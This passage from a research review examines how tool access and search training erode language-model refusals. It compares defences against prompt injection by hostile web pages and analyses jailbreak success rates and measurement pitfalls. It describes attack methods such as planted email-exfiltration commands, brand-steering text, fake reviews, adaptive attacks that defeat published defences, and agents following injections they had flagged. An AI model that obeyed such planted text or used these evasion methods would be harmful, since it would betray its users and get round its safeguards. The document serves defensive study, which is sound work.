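The two teams draw different conclusions from similar measurements. For Llama 3.1-8B, Rodríguez and colleagues' measure of separation fell from 0.947 in chat to 0.809 with tools, close to Pan and colleagues' figures of 0.927 and 0.740. Pan and colleagues emphasize the loss, while Rodríguez and colleagues emphasize how much separation remains. SafeKeep is consistent with either interpretation. Its safety check may work because plain text gives a clearer signal, or because a yes-or-no question turns an existing signal into a decision.

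The refusal direction also does not fully predict a model's behavior. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, with and without tools. Fixed rules checked the tool calls for violations, such as requesting protected patient data or skipping a required approval. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe call when the model had tools.

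The refusal score fell in four of the five models, and a low score predicted an unsafe call in all of them. If the low score were the main cause, restoring it should prevent most unsafe calls. Gupta and colleagues set each model's score back to its value in chat, which stopped 90% of Gemma 3 27B's unsafe calls but only 13% to 34% of the other four models'. It also worked mainly by stopping the model from calling any tool. At least 80% of the calls that the models still made were unsafe.

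In Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3, removing the refusal direction increased refusals in chat, the opposite of what the theory predicts. So the direction helps predict what a model will do, but it doesn't control refusal in every model. The specifications also may not explain the whole gap, because the study's requests with tools asked for those tools by name.

Adding explicit safety rules to the developer's instructions helped in some cases. The share of refused requests that led to unsafe calls fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3, from 37% to 11% for Llama 3.1-70B, and from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

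### Training for accurate search

An agent trained to answer factual questions earns its reward by finding the right page, and the best query is often one that closely matches the question. Searching this way is dangerous when the question is harmful. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation by training Qwen-2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.2-3B to search, with rewards for correct answers. They then compared the trained models with the originals on harmful requests.

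In normal use, the training did not seem to weaken refusals. On a scale from 0 to 100, the refusal scores of the trained and original models differed by less than one point (92.5 and 91.8 for Qwen, 97.1 and 96.2 for Llama). The trained Qwen model typically turned a harmful request into a safe search, such as looking up the legal consequences of money laundering when asked how to do it. But the trained Llama model wrote harmful queries in 57.1% of the cases where it searched the web, so a model can have a high refusal score and still make unsafe searches.

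When the researchers made the models search before they could refuse, the trained models' scores fell by up to 69.6% for query safety, 31.8% for answer safety and 23.8% for refusal. The original models' scores fell less, and these models more often rephrased the request as a safe search or stopped after one search. The trained models tended to continue with several harmful searches, each on a different part of the task.

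The models' queries also became closer in meaning to the harmful request, with similarity rising from 0.62 to 0.86 for Qwen and from 0.79 to 0.91 for Llama (1 means identical). Over 200 training steps, accuracy on factual questions rose while the queries became less safe. This is the pattern to expect if the reward favors queries that repeat the question.

Yang and colleagues also found a direction in the models' hidden states that distinguishes harmful from safe queries. Shifting the original Qwen model's hidden states along it raised the safety score of its queries from 36.1 to 64.5. By the end of training, the models' hidden states had moved about 2.5 times as far toward the harmful end as those of the original models. For Qwen, this direction was almost perpendicular to the refusal direction, so a model can drift toward harmful queries with little change in its tendency to refuse. This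 would explain why Qwen's behavior in normal use looked the same.

The repair subtracts a penalty from the reward during training:

r = r_task − λ · p_q

Here r_task is the reward for a correct answer. The penalty p_q measures how far the hidden state points toward the harmful end when a query begins, and is zero if it points the other way. The researchers measured the penalty in an unchanged copy of the original model, so the model in training could not lower it by altering how it represents queries. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the main results used λ = 16.

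With the penalty, query safety returned to the original models' level within 200 steps, with little loss of accuracy and 0.3% more computing. The training used only harmless questions, but about one in ten of the queries was still rated slightly harmful, and penalizing these was enough to teach the model to phrase its queries more cautiously. When the researchers trained a model only on harmful requests, with the penalty but no reward for correct answers, it stopped searching or produced meaningless queries.

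As a check, Yang and colleagues replaced the harmful-query direction with a random one, and query safety did not recover. But no query in that run pointed in a direction that incurred a penalty, so the model in effect trained without one. The check shows that adding the extra step to the software is not enough, but a penalty on some other direction might still help. They also tested the repair only under the condition that had revealed the problem, and an attacker who knew about the penalty might find another way to get harmful queries. Restoring query safety to its original level doesn't make the models safe, since the original models also wrote unsafe queries under that condition.

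Zhan and colleagues' results only partly fit this explanation. Their accuracy-trained 7B agent became more harmful in normal use, where Yang and colleagues saw almost no change in refusals. The studies also disagree about training algorithms: Yang and colleagues found that GRPO damaged query safety more than PPO did, but in Zhan and colleagues' tests, PPO raised the rate of harmful answers and GRPO lowered it. Both findings could be true, because Yang and colleagues scored queries under an artificial condition and Zhan and colleagues scored answers in normal use. Still, the effect of search training depends on details that nobody has identified.

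### Testing the explanations against each other

Documents make models less safe even without tools. When the software added documents to the input, with no tool specification or extra search training, Qwen-2.5-7B's harmful answers on StrongREJECT more than tripled. Zhan and colleagues' search agents were told how to search in ordinary prose instead of a structured specification, and the 7B agent still gave almost twice as many harmful answers as the plain model. Structured specifications therefore can't be the only cause of the increase.

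Retrieved text can't be the only cause either, because in the experiments by Pan and colleagues and by Rodríguez and colleagues, refusals fell before any tool had returned anything.

Nawal and colleagues came closest to separating the two. They gave eight open models the same web pages in different ways and scored the answers for harm.

| What the model received | Tool available | Average harm score (1 to 5) |
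|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, no page | No | 1.80 |
| Page pasted into the request | No | 2.47 |
| Page fetched first, harmful request in the next message | Yes | 2.44 |
| Page fetched in response to the harmful request | Yes | 2.66 |
| Unrelated page fetched in response to the harmful request | Yes | 1.72 |

Of the 0.86-point increase, the page alone accounts for 0.67, or nearly four-fifths. Having a tool available seems to add nothing by itself, since the score was about the same when the model had fetched the page earlier (2.44) as when it had no tool (2.47). The remaining increase appeared when the model fetched the page in response to the harmful request. Nawal and colleagues call this "commitment bias", because a model that has already acted on a request may be less likely to refuse it. Part of the difference has a simpler explanation, since adding a harmless exchange at the start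 of the conversation produced about a third of the same benefit. For three of the eight models, however, pasting the page in was slightly worse than letting the model fetch it.

This seems to contradict Pan and colleagues, who found that tool specifications had a large effect. But Nawal and colleagues scored written answers based on a single page, while Pan and colleagues studied requests for actions, such as calling a tool that does damage. Specifications may matter more when the harm comes from the action. Nawal and colleagues also had no condition with a tool specification and no page, so they could not measure the specification's effect on its own.

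An experiment would separate the three causes by varying all of them in one model. Researchers would send the same harmful requests to the model before and after search training, with and without documents on the subject. In each case, they would include no tool specification, a plain-text one or a structured one, which makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 conditions. The software would insert the documents, so that the model's decision whether to search could not affect what it received. The same judge would grade every answer.

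If the format of the specification weakens refusals, the harmful-output rate should rise with a structured specification even when there are no documents, and should drop again when the same specification is in plain text. If retrieved text is sufficient, the rate should rise with documents and no specification. The design would also show whether the two make each other worse:

Interaction = H(both) − H(documents only) − H(specification only) + H(neither)

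Suppose the rate of harm is 10% with neither documents nor a specification, 30% with documents alone, 20% with a specification alone and 60% with both. The interaction is then 60 − 30 − 20 + 10 = 20 percentage points of harm beyond the sum of the two separate effects.

Measuring the effect of search training would require a further round in which the model writes its own queries, because Yang and colleagues found most of the damage there. Even then, the experiment could not show whether the sensitivity to specifications arises in a model's first training on general text, in its safety training or when it learns to use tools. Rodríguez and colleagues could not tell either. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the test on copies of one model saved at each stage.

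There may also be causes beyond these three. In Lee and colleagues' chemistry tests, the Biomni scaffold made GPT-5.5 far easier to attack even with its tools switched off, which neither retrieved text nor a working tool can explain. The scaffold's instructions are an obvious candidate, so the experiment should keep them identical in all 12 conditions and then vary them separately.

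## Defences against hostile pages and what each assumes

Every defense against hostile pages assumes something about the attack. Suppose the purifier agent opens three hostile pages. The first contains a command to email the user's request to a stranger, the second contains a command to recommend a certain brand, and the third is a fake review with a false noise figure and no command. A defense that reliably blocks the email may have no effect on the fake review.

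### Ranking the sources of instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) introduced the ranking of instructions that OpenAI uses, which puts retrieved text last. They argued that attacks work because models often give a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's. To create training data, they used an automated attacker to plant instructions in search results, then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the answer it would have given without the planted text.

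Wallace and colleagues assumed that the model should ignore every instruction in a web page. This is simpler than judging each one, but it rules out some useful advice, such as a review site's tip to check the price of replacement filters. They did not apply such a strict rule to users' instructions because it would have made the model much less useful.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the ranking as a rule about sets of responses. B₀ contains every response the model could give. C₁ contains the responses that satisfy the highest-ranked instructions, C₂ those that satisfy the next, and so on. For each rank i,

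B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i if the two sets have a response in common, and B_i = B_{i−1} if they don't.

The model therefore follows a lower-ranked instruction only if it can do so without breaking a higher-ranked one. Suppose the developer allows email only to the user. Emailing a stranger would break this rule, so the model ignores the page's command to do so. The command to recommend a certain brand is harder to handle. The user asked for a choice and ruled out no brand, so a response can follow both the user's request and the page's command, and the formula taken literally would let the page determine the choice. The *Model Spec* avoids this problem by giving retrieved text no authority of its own.

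Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini to keep obeying higher-ranked instructions when lower-ranked text tries to override them. In each exercise, an attacking model wrote the lower-ranked text, tried it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised it, and a short program checked whether the final response still obeyed the higher-ranked instruction. The average score on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human attackers who adapted to the model's responses, the score rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so the trained model still failed about one time in eight. Training also made its ordinary chat answers slightly less appealing, and their win rate against the older model o1 fell from 71% to 66%.

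The ranking works only if the scaffold labels each text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) treats correct labeling as a security requirement because models give more influence to any text with a privileged label. Even correct labels don't help against the fake review, because it contains no instruction.

### Marking retrieved text as data

A developer who can't retrain a model can mark the retrieved text instead. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft tested three ways of doing this in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). The software can put symbols at the start and end of the text, put a special character between all the words, or encode the whole text in a form the model can decode. The developer's instructions explain the marking and tell the model not to obey anything inside the marked text.

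The researchers used 1,000 documents containing variations of one simple attack, a command to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarized the documents, a warning alone barely helped. Adding symbols at the start and end of each document cut the attack success rate by about half, and marking every word lowered it from around 50% to 3.1%. Encoding the documents lowered it to zero, but GPT-3.5 Turbo then made more mistakes in its work.

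Hines and colleagues designed the marks as a continuous signal of where the text came from. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which describes inserting a mark every eight characters in emails, instead attributes the benefit mainly to breaking up the tokens of the planted commands. This made the model less likely to interpret them as commands. If this explanation is right, the model has not learned to separate data from instructions, and the protection depends on how the tokenizer splits the attack's text.

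### Detecting injections

A detector reads each page before the agent does and removes those that seem to contain an injection. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 general-purpose and specialized models as detectors, along with small models they trained themselves. Their October 2026 benchmark has 38,675 pairs of web pages. The pages in a pair are identical except that one contains an injection, so a detector can't do well just by learning which topics or layouts are common among hostile pages.

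In 32,187 pairs, the injection came from a real page that a deployed browser agent had opened between September 2025 and September 2026. The agent's classifier and keyword rules first picked out about 1.09 million different pages. Three AI models then voted twice on each page, and 58,036 pages received at least four of the six votes. This selection left out any injection the voting models missed, which probably makes detectors look better than they are.

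| Detector | Attacks caught (approximate) | Harmless pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard (the researchers' own) | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 22.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 1.4% |

*Results for pages in HTML. The middle column follows from each detector's accuracy and its rate of false alarms.*

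Most of the models caught nearly every attack but also flagged many harmless pages. A research agent using GPT-6 Astra as its filter would lose about 14 of every 100 harmless pages it read. Hostile pages are rare, so false alarms would outnumber the attacks caught. If one page in 1,000 contained an injection, Astra would discard about 148 harmless pages for every hostile one it caught, and BrowseSafe-Guard would discard about 14.

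BrowseSafe-Guard had an advantage because the researchers trained it on other pairs from the same benchmark. It also did worse when they converted the pages to Markdown, a simpler text format, and flagged 7.4% of the harmless ones. But it costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages to run, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading general models.

A model can recognize an injection and still follow it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also had 15 of the models carry out a task on each hostile page. In 74% of the cases where a model followed the injection, it had flagged that page in the detection test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about 20% of pages, and GPT-5.5 on 2%. A separate check before the agent reads a page can therefore help even if the same model does both jobs.

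Injection detectors assume that an attack looks like an injection. The detector that Luo and colleagues used removed every page with a planted instruction without removing any harmless pages, but it did nothing against their made-up product criteria. It also increased tokens per run by about 69%. Dong and colleagues tried a detector that looks for unreliable claims instead, but it missed more than half of the bad pages.

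### Scoring and combining sources

Other defences rely on a page's source instead of its text. AuthRank, which Luo and colleagues review, scores a source's authority from the links between sources. An agent could use such scores to trust an established testing magazine more than a new site. This assumes that attackers can't easily tamper with an authoritative source. The WARP attack breaks this assumption by adding a sentence to a popular page, where the added text benefits from the page's reputation. An agent could ignore forums and other user-written pages, but it would lose the advice of people who have owned a purifier for years, and other kinds of page can be hostile too.

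Aggregation limits how much any single page can affect the answer. In RobustRAG, the model first answers the question from each retrieved passage separately, and the system then combines the answers. A simple vote shows how this can provide a guarantee, although RobustRAG's own method is more elaborate. Suppose the leading purifier has m more votes than the runner-up. An attacker who replaces one page can move a vote from the leader to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 2. Replacing k pages reduces the lead by at most 2k, so the winner stays the same if

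2k < m

If eight of ten honest pages favor one purifier and two favor another, the first leads by six. The result stays the same if hostile pages replace any two of the ten, but replacing three could produce a tie. This guarantee covers false claims as well as commands, because it doesn't depend on what the hostile pages contain.

This defence assumes that honest pages are in the majority. An attacker can more easily outnumber them on subjects that few people write about, and honest reviewers may disagree so much that the lead is already small. The guarantee also covers only one round of retrieval, as Luo and colleagues point out, whereas in research the pages from one round influence the next round's queries. Reading each page separately also keeps the model from combining information from several pages, which is how the purifier agent worked out filter costs.

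A developer can tell the agent to rely only on claims that several independent sources support. Luo and colleagues' version of this prompt made agents choose the attacker's product less often. But under attack, the agents also chose the best product less often, in 66.2% of runs, down from 73.1%. They named no winner in 22.5% of runs.

### When the attacker adapts

Researchers often test a defense on a fixed collection of old attacks, which assumes that attackers won't adapt to the defense. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, using adaptive attacks, which are designed to get past a particular defense. For most of the 12, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero.

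| Kind of defense | Number tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions or marking | 3 | Over 95% |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Filters | 4 | Over 90% for three, 71% for the other |
| Checks based on information hidden from the attacker | 2 | One failed in every case; 76% to 95% for the other |

In tests of spotlighting, about 1% of a fixed set of attacks succeeded, but adaptive attacks succeeded over 95% of the time. Combining several filters did not solve the problem. On a selection of scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69%, while participants in a public competition collectively succeeded in all of them.

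These attackers had large computing budgets, and when they tested filters, they saw the filter's confidence score after each attempt. Someone who posts a web page usually gets much less feedback. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. Their results show that a low success rate for old attacks is poor evidence of security, but don't measure how often a defence would fail in ordinary use.

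Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on more recent agents. They gave an automated attacker up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks, starting with an injection from their benchmark. The table shows five of the seven agents they tested.

| Agent | Original injection | After adaptation | Adapted, to change the answer | Adapted, to change files or other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
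| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

*Share of tasks on which the attacker achieved its goal.*

Every agent looked safe against the original injections, but adapted ones revealed large differences between agents. Even the most resistant agents were much easier to trick into giving a wrong answer than into taking an unwanted action. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, so these rates may not apply to their latest products.

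### Separating planning from reading

Some designs limit the damage a model can do if it obeys a hostile page. In April 2023, Willison proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model plans the work and controls the tools but receives no outside text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Google DeepMind's CaMeL is a working system based on this idea. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the system in detail.

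For the purifier request, the privileged model would receive only the user's words and the developer's instructions, including descriptions of the tools. It would then write a short program with steps like these:

1. Search for tests of air purifiers.
2. Open the first five results.
3. Have the quarantined model compare three machines and choose one.
4. Email its answer to the user's own address.

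An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and stores each step's result without showing it to the privileged model. If the quarantined model reads the command to email a stranger and tries to follow it, it can only write something in its answer, because it has no email tool. The program sends one email, to the user, and nothing on the page can add another.

The two-model design can still fail if the user wants the choice sent to a landlord whose address is in an old email. When the quarantined model looks for the address, a hostile email could make it return the attacker's address instead. CaMeL addresses this by tagging each piece of data. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the tags record where the data came from and who may read it, and the interpreter checks them against a policy before each tool call. Because the landlord's address came from an email, the interpreter can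 block the message or ask the user to approve it, unless the address is already on a trusted list.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyzes these designs with computer-checked proofs. With two models but no tags, an injection can't add a tool call, but it can make the quarantined model copy private notes into a reply that the program then sends. For its example, the paper proves that CaMeL-style tags keep the notes private however the quarantined model behaves. Among other conditions, the proof assumes that the attacker can't see the contents of blocked requests, which may reveal information. Some programs need tags that reflect which branch the program followed as well as where the data came from.

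*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others, as some deep research systems do. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent used it separately. The protection was incomplete because text that one agent treated as untrusted could reach the next agent as part of its instructions. In one demonstration, three agents that each used CaMeL still sent job applicants' details to an outsider. A version that kept instructions and data separate between agents reduced the attack success rate to 0.0%. Agents using it completed somewhat fewer tasks, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

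Separating planning from reading reduces performance more when the planner can't predict what the agent will encounter. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner had to prepare for many possible screens in advance, so its programs had about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 in a simpler test. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models, and a deceptive page could still lead the agent down the wrong branch. Foerster and colleagues therefore distinguish control over which actions a program can take from control over the data it uses, and separating planning from reading guarantees only the first.

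### A safe email with the wrong purifier

In the four-step program, the quarantined model reads all three hostile pages. It can't email a stranger, but it may follow the command to recommend a certain brand or use the false noise figure. The interpreter could then email a bad recommendation to the intended recipient without breaking any rule. Tags don't solve this problem because all the evidence about purifiers comes from untrusted pages, so a policy that kept such data out of the email would block every recommendation.

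The program also lacks the search for filter prices that improved the original answer, because CaMeL's planner writes the program before the system reads any pages. The planner could include a step where the quarantined model suggests further searches, but web pages would then influence those searches again. Luo and colleagues conclude that designs like CaMeL can protect actions such as sending a report but not the direction of research, because a research agent is useful when it adjusts its plan to what it reads.

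One defence tries to keep hostile pages from redirecting the agent's research by discarding follow-up queries that are too far from the user's question. Its developers tested it on ten queries and found that it lowered the rate at which hostile content infected the research from 38.5% to 18.3%. In a later experiment by Luo and colleagues, the defence failed, removing only 39.2% of the queries about the attacker's criterion, along with 9.1% of normal queries.

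### Checking links and asking the user

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how Safe Url, the company's check for private data in web addresses, handles links. The agent opens an address automatically only if an independent web crawler with no access to users' conversations has already found that exact address on the public web. Otherwise, the agent tries another site or the user receives a warning. If a hostile page tried to make the purifier agent open an address containing the user's name and health details, the crawler would probably never have seen that address, so the agent would not open it automatically.

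OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites insufficient because a trusted site can redirect visitors elsewhere. A strict list would also cause many false alarms, which can teach people to click through warnings without thinking. The check on exact addresses assumes that an address already on the public web is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets. OpenAI acknowledges that this check does not assess what the page contains. If the fake purifier review has an ordinary public address, the agent can open it without a warning.

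User confirmation assumes that the user can recognize a problem and is paying attention. People who receive constant requests may start approving everything. CaMeL has this weakness too, because its interpreter may need to ask the user when a policy can't settle a case. Willison notes that even experts make such mistakes, citing Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged.

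Asking the user to confirm is more useful for rare actions with serious consequences, such as purchases, than for every page an agent opens. OpenAI also advises users to give agents specific tasks and limit their access to logged-in accounts. A request to compare three purifiers gives a hostile page less opportunity than a request to read all new email and do whatever seems necessary.

### Can prompt injection be solved?

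OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and wrote in December 2025 that its nature makes firm guarantees difficult. The company tries to reduce the risk by finding attacks before outsiders do. It trained a model to attack its browser agent, using a simulator that returned the agent's full reasoning and actions after each attempt. Outsiders can't see that reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker has an advantage. In one attack it found, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the user's chief executive. OpenAI then trained the agent against the attacker's best attacks and released the improved version to all the browser's users.

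The training that failed in Nasr and colleagues' tests was different because it relied on fixed or weak attacks. They note that image-recognition models became meaningfully robust only when developers generated strong attacks throughout training, and even then only against the kinds of attack used in training. OpenAI's figures fit this pattern, since GPT-6 Astra withstood the company's own automated attacks better than it withstood Gray Swan's.

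Willison argues that in application security "99% is a failing grade" because an attacker only has to find the remaining 1%. OpenAI's automated attacks on Astra succeeded 0.21% of the time. At that rate, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of at least one success in 330 attempts, if the attempts were independent. Repeated attempts don't weaken a rule enforced by ordinary software, which is the main argument for guarantees by design.

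The CaMeL paper doesn't claim to solve prompt injection either. Someone has to write and maintain the security policies, and users have to approve some actions. OpenAI uses fixed rules as well as training. According to OpenAI, most of the attacks it knows of that try to extract secrets from ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, and Safe Url handles the cases in which it complies. The disagreement is mainly about how much to rely on the model's judgment.

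The case for guarantees is stronger for actions than for recommendations, because software can check whether an email is addressed to the user. It can't check in a comparable way whether an air purifier is the best choice, because the evidence comes from the same web that the attacker can write on. A model with better judgment can be less likely to make a wrong recommendation, but no current design guarantees a right one.

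## How these attacks compare with jailbreaks of chat-only models

A chat-only model has no search tool and outputs only text. A successful jailbreak of a search agent can also yield current information and sometimes actions. In the table, "hostile page" means a page with a planted instruction or a deliberately false claim.

| | Jailbreak of a chat-only model | Jailbreak of a search agent | Hostile page |
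|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | A conversation with the model | A conversation with the agent | A page, or a comment on one, that the agent may retrieve |
| Victim | Usually people outside the conversation | Usually people outside the conversation | Usually the user |
| People one attack can reach | One user per conversation, though the answer may harm many | The same, plus anyone the agent's tools can contact | Everyone whose agent reads the page |
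| What the attacker must know | Little, because replies show what works | Little, for the same reason | Users' likely questions, and sometimes the agent's tools |
| Kind of harm | Forbidden text | Forbidden text based on current sources, and harmful actions | Wrong answers, leaked data, unwanted actions |
| What the user can notice | Everything, but the user is the attacker | Most of it, but the user is the attacker | Often nothing |
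| Guardrail that should stop it | Refusal training and output filters | The same, applied also to queries and actions | Ranking of instructions, limits on tools, confirmation, comparison of sources |

A jailbreaker usually needs an account, which the provider can close if they keep sending harmful requests. Someone who writes a hostile page has no such account, so they are harder to punish, but their attack is also harder to deliver because a search engine has to return the page.

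Whether the user will help block an attack depends on whom it harms. If a page has told the purifier agent to email a stranger, the user won't want the message sent and may stop it when the agent asks for confirmation. But a user who jailbreaks an agent to track an ex-partner will approve every step, so asking for confirmation doesn't prevent the attack.

A jailbreak of a chat-only model produces an answer in one conversation. That answer can still harm many people, for instance if it is a scam email that the user sends to thousands, but anyone else who wants the model's help has to repeat the attack. A hostile web page can affect many users of a search agent without further effort from its author, even if they ask different questions.

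Someone attacking a chat model sees each refusal and can reword the request. An attacker who writes a web page for search agents to read rarely learns which agents read it or what they did with it, and has to guess what users will ask.

The harm from a chat model's answer depends on someone using it, whereas an agent with the right tools can write a threat and send it. But a jailbreak of an agent has to last longer. In *AgentHarm*, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) note that models often start to comply and then refuse. By then a chat model may already have given harmful information, while an agent that stops halfway leaves the task unfinished.

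A user whose agent reads a hostile page may see a normal answer, because the agent can leave the harmful action out of its reply. A safe final answer can also hide earlier harm in a jailbreak. In *SoK*, a survey of 116 jailbreak attacks and 63 defenses, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that an agent's plans, memory and tool calls may remain unsafe even when a filter has blocked the harmful response.

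Refusal training is the main guardrail against jailbreaks, but it does little against hostile pages, because the user's request is harmless.

### Current results for chat jailbreaks

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests in categories such as fraud, cybercrime and child safety. An AI model without safety training wrote most of the attacks. Five models from different companies judged the apparent successes, and Franco counted only those that at least four of the five considered harmful.

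| Kind of attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search through many versions of a request, guided by the replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Repeated rewriting after refusals (partial test) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewrite, with no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises, such as encodings | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

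*Share of attempts that produced a harmful answer.*

Fixed disguises have almost stopped working on these models, but adaptive attacks still succeed regularly. The newest model, Fable 5.1, was also the easiest to persuade. Franco used a newer attacking model against it than against the other two, which may explain part of the increase, and is more confident that there was an increase than in its size.

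The results also give a rough idea of how much feedback helps an attacker. The guided search succeeded about 12 times as often as the single persuasive rewrite against Fable 5, but only slightly more often against Fable 5.1. If injections follow the same pattern as jailbreaks, a page's author, who gets almost no feedback, would be at a large disadvantage with some models and a small one with others.

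Fable 5's low attack success rates are partly due to empty responses, which can't be harmful. It returned them to 43.9% of the searches and persuasive rewrites. When Franco counted only attempts that drew a reply, the guided search succeeded about as often against Fable 5 (9.7%) as against Opus 4.8 (10.1%), but persuasion still succeeded less often against Fable 5 (0.7%) than against Opus 4.8 (3.1%).

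Franco tested the models without the instructions, filters and monitoring used in a finished product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that the safety instructions used on claude.ai improved the model's handling of harmful requests. The rates in a finished product are therefore probably lower than those Franco measured.

People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, but Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1 in its cybersecurity tests, while Franco counted 1,282 harmful answers from the same model. These findings can both be right, because only 17 of those answers concerned cybersecurity and Franco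 counted harmful answers regardless of severity.

### What the percentages count

Fable 5.1's 8.75% is close to the 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the 2026 prompt injection competition only by coincidence, because the two figures were measured under different conditions.

| Rate and model | What counts as a success | Who wrote the attack | What counts as one try | Must the attack stay hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
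| 90.5%, GPT-4.1-mini | A misleading page or planted instruction produces the bad answer | An AI model, before the test | One answer, on a case that had already misled a small model | No |
| 8.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro | The agent takes a harmful action | Competition participants | One text, including failed drafts | Yes, in most scenarios |
| 0.5%, Claude Opus 4.5 | The agent takes a harmful action | Competition participants | One text, including failed drafts | Yes, in most scenarios |
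| 8.75%, Claude Fable 5.1 | The model gives a harmful answer in chat | An AI model that revised its prompts | A search of up to three rounds, with several prompts | No |

The 8.5% and 0.5% rates come from one competition with one set of rules, so they support the conclusion that Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to hijack in that competition. Neither rate can be compared with the 90.5%, which comes from the SAFESEARCH benchmark and mostly measures how often agents accept false claims.

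Even within one study, the success rate depends on whether it is calculated from attempts or submissions. Participants in the competition tried 271,588 texts and, after seeing how the agent responded, submitted 67,634 of them for judging. Dziemian and colleagues report 8,648 successes, which is 3.2% of the attempts but 12.8% of the submissions.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates should be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and measure those quantities accurately.

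A published comparison of two jailbreak methods reported success rates of 89% and 31%, but it gave the methods unequal numbers of tries. The first method's rate was based on the most harmful of 392 responses per request, while the second's was based on a single response. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Most of the difference between the reported rates could therefore come from the number of tries.

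Chouldechova and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 harmful requests without any jailbreak. They sampled 50 responses to each request at a very random setting, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model. Simple repetition seems to do almost as well as a sophisticated attack, although the two studies used different judges.

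Judges cause the second kind of problem. If α is the true success rate, the rate that a study can expect to report is

reported rate = (share of harmful answers caught) × α + (share of safe answers wrongly flagged) × (1 − α)

Suppose two models both give harmful answers half the time. If the judge flags 90% of the first model's harmful answers and 30% of its safe ones, the measured rate of harmful answers is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 60%. If the judge flags 76% of the second model's harmful answers and 16% of its safe ones, the measured rate is 46%. The second model looks safer, even though the judge is right 80% of the time for both.

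Results from Franco's panel depended heavily on the judge and on how many votes were required. The strictest judge confirmed 20.0% of the apparent jailbreaks it reviewed, while the most lenient confirmed 66.5%. For the guided search and persuasion combined, Opus 4.8 looks slightly less safe than Fable 5.1 if one vote out of five is enough (10.4% against 9.9%), but Fable 5.1 looks about three times worse if the vote must be unanimous (4.1% against 1.4%).

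### Repeated exposure to hostile pages

A low success rate can still matter if an agent meets many hostile pages. If each page has a probability p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n pages succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each hostile page has an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10%. If each has an 8.5% chance, this rises to 1 − 0.915²⁰, or about 83%.

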